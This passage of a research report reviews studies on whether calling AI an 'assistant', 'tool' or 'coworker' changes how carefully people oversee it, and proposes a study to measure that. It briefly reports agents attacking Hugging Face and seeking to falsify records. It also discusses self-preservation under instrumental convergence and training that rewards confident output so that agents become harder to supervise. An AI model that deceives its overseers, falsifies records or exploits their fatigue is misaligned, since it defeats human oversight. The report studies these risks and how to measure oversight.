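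The subgroup result needs some caution because it rests on at most about 290 managers, or fewer than 100 for each label, and the sample as a whole showed no effect. The researchers had a reason to expect the result, since a job title for software is more believable where the company has made it official. But companies that put AI on their charts also tend to be larger, and their managers use and like AI more, so something other than the chart could explain the label's effect there. The paper is marked preliminary. BCG, the consulting firm that employs several of the researchers, later published a summary, *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which reports an 18% fall in errors caught, compared with 16% in the paper.

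If the result holds, it counts against the simplest version of the worry about augmentation, because managers checked more carefully when the label was "tool", which kept them in charge. Shneiderman, who objected to calling computers teammates, would have predicted this. The result is less reassuring about "copilot", "pair programmer" and "virtual collaborator", which also suggest that a person is in charge but make the software sound more like a colleague.

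In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that describing AI as a tool may also make people more comfortable with it. They randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to watch either no video or a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The three videos had the same introduction, conclusion and narrator.

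People who saw the tool video rated their trust in the models' output at 4.77 out of 7, compared with 4.31 for those who saw the companion video. The other two groups' ratings fell in between, so we can't tell whether the tool video raised trust or the companion video lowered it. There was a clearer difference in how confident people were that they could get a language model to do what they wanted. The tool group averaged 5.39, against 4.70 for people who saw no video. This was the closest the experiment came to measuring a sense of control. However, the tool video explained what language models are good for, so the extra confidence may have been partly justified.

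The companion video, which gave the friendliest of the three descriptions, made people slightly more willing to attribute mental capacities, such as having intentions, to the models. Its viewers rated the models 2.76 out of 7 on these capacities on average, compared with 2.40 among the other participants.

These beliefs had little effect on how much people relied on an AI model's answers. Nine months later, Chen and colleagues showed the videos to a new sample of 604 people, who also answered hard factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. People gave the same answer as Theta between 74% and 77% of the time, whichever video they had seen. The one exception was that when Theta contradicted itself, people who had watched the machine video agreed with it 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all groups.

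The two experiments' findings are compatible, because a person can trust a tool and still feel responsible for checking it. Neither experiment tested whether people thought the software might do something nobody had requested. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) points out that most research on trust concerns systems that recommend or inform. When an agent sends an email, its user has to judge both whether the email is correct and whether the agent should have sent it. Teoh's survey came closer to this by asking drivers what they thought they could safely leave to a car, but it tested brand names rather than the word "assistant".

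### Tools, coworkers and people who work on AI

Outside experiments, people choose their own words, and their choices may reveal what they already believe. Anthis and colleagues conducted 57 interviews with 44 AI professionals, 13 of whom they interviewed in both 2021 and 2023. They used software to find recurring topics in 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, then asked the professionals about those topics.

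The professionals disagreed about what AI is. One, whom the researchers call Pradeep, said, "It's an assistant, not an automation." Sergio called talk of AI coworkers "more a marketing ploy" and said "it's still a tool". Raymond would call a chatbot an "early proto-entity" but not an entity. Diana loved her conversations with one, but they also scared her.

Anthis and colleagues concluded that people mostly debate AI's role on a single scale from tool to coworker, although some researchers use two dimensions. In one such scheme, a "servant" has little autonomy and a lot of human involvement, while an "assistant" has the reverse. Anthis and colleagues suspect that public discussion reduces schemes like this to a choice between a tool and everything else. A buyer could then take "assistant" to mean something close to a tool, although the scheme's designers meant nearly the opposite.

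The interviews also show that the idea of the obedient machine has survived since Samuel's reply to Wiener. Paul, who had served on the AI ethics committee of a large international organisation, said that we can't call AI evil for following instructions, and that the blame belongs to whoever gave the order. Raymond, by contrast, worried that a creative and malicious person could do enormous damage with tools that never refuse, and wanted AI intelligent enough to say no. Both men were thinking mainly about bad orders, and neither remark covers a machine that causes harm while carrying out a reasonable one.

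Anthis and colleagues write that they did not measure the effect of frames on how AI develops. They found their interviewees through LinkedIn events about AI, so the sample leans towards people who enjoy discussing it. The interviews are good evidence that professionals hold these views, but they can't show whether calling AI an "assistant" made Pradeep worry less or whether he chose the word because he was already less worried.

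Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of beliefs. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Experts who thought future AIs would be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn AI off if it behaves badly. They were less familiar with AI safety research. Across the whole sample, 63% had never heard of, or knew only the name of, instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would all tend to pursue things like self-preservation.

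We would expect this pattern if thinking of AI as a tool discouraged researchers from studying how it might escape control. We would also expect it if people who hadn't read the arguments assumed that AI would remain a tool, or if people with good technical reasons to expect that saw no point in reading further. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied. Around 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, most from a single fellowship, and they rejected the claim that AI can always be switched off much more strongly than the academics did.

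Some people who held the tool view also thought the risks deserved concern. In Field's sample, 37% agreed that future AIs would be tools without goals, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 14% agreed with both.

### News coverage and competition between fears

News coverage suggests that public concern about controlling AI did not shrink while companies were selling assistants. In a study published in 2017, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analysed 30 years of articles about AI in *The New York Times*. According to a summary by Anthis and colleagues, concern about losing control of AI grew over the period, as did hope for benefits such as better healthcare. The last years of that period included the arrival of Siri and IBM's promotion of "augmented intelligence".

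Concern might have grown faster without those products, and counting articles cannot rule this out. AI also became more capable over the same years, which gave journalists more to write about regardless of what companies called it. A more useful analysis would check whether articles that call a product an assistant mention unintended actions less often than articles that call the same product an agent. Even then, a difference might appear because journalists who were already worried chose the word "agent".

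The topics that Anthis and colleagues found in newspapers and on Twitter from 2018 to 2024 include virtual assistants, job replacement, human intervention and existential risk. Newspapers gave relatively more space to components of AI, such as smart-home devices, while Twitter users wrote relatively more about issues such as European law. The topic labelled "existential risk", with words like "take over" and "wipe out", came from Twitter. Newspaper readers may therefore have read about AI more often as a gadget, but newspapers also covered campaigns about existential risk, and the researchers didn't test whether one topic displaced another.

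Researchers have tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms, such as bias and job losses, which is the reverse of the effect this report asks about. Critics have long complained of this distraction, and some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that stories about superintelligence might cause it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in the first half of 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none.

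The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophes by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. Concern about immediate harms didn't consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

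Worrying about one AI risk doesn't seem to make people worry less about others, at least in the minutes after they read some headlines. This makes it somewhat less likely that talk of jobs or deskilling distracts people from loss of control. But describing AI as augmentation is supposed to work by reassuring people, and a reassuring message may have a different effect from a second frightening one. The group that read about AI's benefits is the better comparison, because advertisements for copilots are mostly about benefits. Hoes and Gilardi's analysis concentrates on the distraction argument, but they have published their data, so somebody could easily check whether good news about AI made people less worried about catastrophe.

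Attention may also work differently in institutions, because a funder's budget is limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

Arguments about those larger effects tend to skip steps. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of extinction increases investment in AI, which then distracts from present harms. Supporting that claim would require evidence that the talk increased investment and that the extra investment reduced attention to present harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. The talk did contribute in at least one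 case. Anthis and colleagues note that Sam Altman credited Yudkowsky with a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. Similarly, a claim that calling AI a "copilot" left safety research short of money would need evidence that funders believed the description and would otherwise have paid for the research.

### How risky is augmentation itself?

La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* that augmentation is not inherently safe. If so, a description that makes people relax around AI assistants could do harm. They took 2,078 computer-based job tasks from a US government database and used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to generate 8,356 short scenarios, up to five per task, in which an AI agent could cause trouble. The model also labelled each scenario as automation, where the agent does the task without the worker, or augmentation, where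 it supports the worker.

Capability erosion, in which workers lose skills or stop exercising judgment, made up 21.3% of the scenarios, and 97% of those fell under augmentation. Most of them concerned people who no longer questioned or checked what the agent produced. Erroneous actions, such as misreading data or giving bad advice, were the largest category at 30.6%, and 69.5% of those fell under augmentation.

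The 97% figure largely reflects the definitions, which put nearly all capability erosion under augmentation from the start, because a worker can hardly lose a skill by relying on an agent that has replaced her. According to the researchers' breakdown, roughly 57% of all the scenarios involved augmentation, so its share of erroneous actions was only moderately higher than its share of scenarios overall.

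La Malfa and colleagues asked 45 workers in ten occupations to judge scenarios from their own jobs. On average, the workers rated the scenarios 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility. Each worker rated ten, which gives 450 ratings, but people in the same occupation rated the same ten, so the ratings cover only about 100 different scenarios. A second language model rated the whole set and gave it a higher plausibility score. These checks show that workers can easily imagine the scenarios happening, but not how often they happen, and the researchers warn against reading the percentages as frequencies.

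Only eight of the 8,356 scenarios the model generated about ordinary work involved manipulative behaviour by the agent. In the same year, real agents attacked Hugging Face and looked for ways to falsify their records, so an organisation that based its safeguards on these scenarios would be ready for lazy reviewers but poorly prepared for agents that deceive them. Manipulation could be rare in the scenarios because the model associates workplace AI with helpful software, but the prompt was about individual job tasks, where a conspiracy among agents is hard to fit in.

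*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising AI agents erodes the abilities that supervision needs, or in its words, "oversight degrades the overseer". It starts from Bainbridge's point that operators lose practice when a machine does the work. The paper argues that agents make this worse because the user has to pursue her own goal while supervising an agent that produces plans and actions faster than she can read them. After enough requests for permission, she approves them without paying close attention.

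In research on supervising coding agents, experienced developers took shortcuts. They treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other studies found that seeing an answer first makes people more likely to agree with it, and one found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

Mitchell and colleagues add that training can make an AI agent harder to supervise, which couldn't happen with Bainbridge's machines. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's approval. If a tired user approves whatever sounds confident, the developer may count the approval as success and train the next version to sound even more confident, without intending to make it harder to supervise.

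Parts of this argument are much better supported than others. The evidence that people over-rely on automation is strong and comes from many fields. The essay experiment measured people while they were writing with help, not whether they became worse at supervising an agent. The training loop is a plausible prediction, which the paper calls "potential". The paper also responds to the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by pointing out that an agent asks its user to authorise an action, whereas a search engine gives her something to read. Anthropic's figures suggest some adaptation, since experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than beginners, though they aren't necessarily catching the dangerous actions.

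Mitchell and colleagues propose that an employer plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many a team of reviewers catches, which is roughly what Wiles and colleagues did with their documents. If the number falls over several months, that team's supervision is getting worse. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the agent's, and rotating reviewers between assisted and unassisted work. They warn that employers could misuse this kind of monitoring to evaluate staff.

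Like Bainbridge, these researchers started with how people and machines work together and arrived at a problem of control. People who are only told that they are in charge may not notice that problem.

### Researchers, companies and regulators

Most of the experiments recruited members of the public, who have little influence over whether a company tests an agent for unauthorised actions. Public opinion can still matter through elections and purchases, but a shift of a quarter of a point on a five-point scale is weak evidence that the law would change. AI researchers know far more about the subject than these volunteers, so a short video should affect them less. But they may have used the same vocabulary for twenty years, and no experiment has measured the effect of that.

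Wiles and colleagues have the best evidence about companies, because their subjects were managers doing something like their real jobs. If the subgroup result is right, a label matters more once an organisation has built it into its structure, and experiments that mention a label once will underestimate its effect. But the managers were checking documents, and other people usually decide what an agent may access or how much to spend on testing it. Those decisions determine most of the risk. Lee and colleagues interviewed such people at IBM but didn't vary the wording.

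There seems to be no comparable experiment on regulators, and an experiment on the public would be a poor substitute. When California treated Tesla's cars as driver assistance, officials were applying a definition in the vehicle code, and they might have done the same no matter how worried they were. Wording could influence officials more earlier on, when they decide which products to examine or whom to consult about a new rule.

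### A study that could isolate the effect

A suitable study would recruit people who approve AI systems for use at work, such as security engineers, procurement officers and risk managers. Each would receive a file on the same coding agent, with its permissions, test results and a log of a week's activity. The file would call it an "assistant" for one group, an "autonomous agent" for another and "the software" for a third. The third group is needed to tell whether a difference between the other two arises because "assistant" lowers concern or because "agent" raises it.

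The researchers should also have the software ask for approval before each action in half the files and act by itself in the other half. If "assistant" makes people overlook autonomy, the gap between the groups should be larger when the software acts by itself.

Participants would first list the risks they could think of, before seeing any checklist. They would then divide 100 hours of testing among output quality, data security, misuse and unintended actions, and choose which permissions to grant the agent. The agent's log would contain one unauthorised action, such as turning off a backup, and the researchers would record who noticed it and whom they blamed. People who didn't know which label each participant had seen would score the lists of risks.

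The sample has to be fairly large. Suppose that 30% of people who read about "the software" mention unintended actions, and that calling it an "assistant" reduces this to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the researchers would need about 290 people for each label, or nearly 900 in total. This total is about three times the size of the subgroup in which Wiles and colleagues found their effect. Testing whether the label matters more for the more autonomous version would take considerably more people.

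A large company could then run a longer version with real software. It would give every team the same agent but randomly assign each team a different name for it, because colleagues on the same team would soon discuss the agent with each other. After six months, it could compare how many permissions each team had granted, how often people read the logs, and how many planted errors they had caught. Researchers could also give regulators mock applications that differ only in the product's description, and record how many questions each regulator asks about what the system can do without approval.
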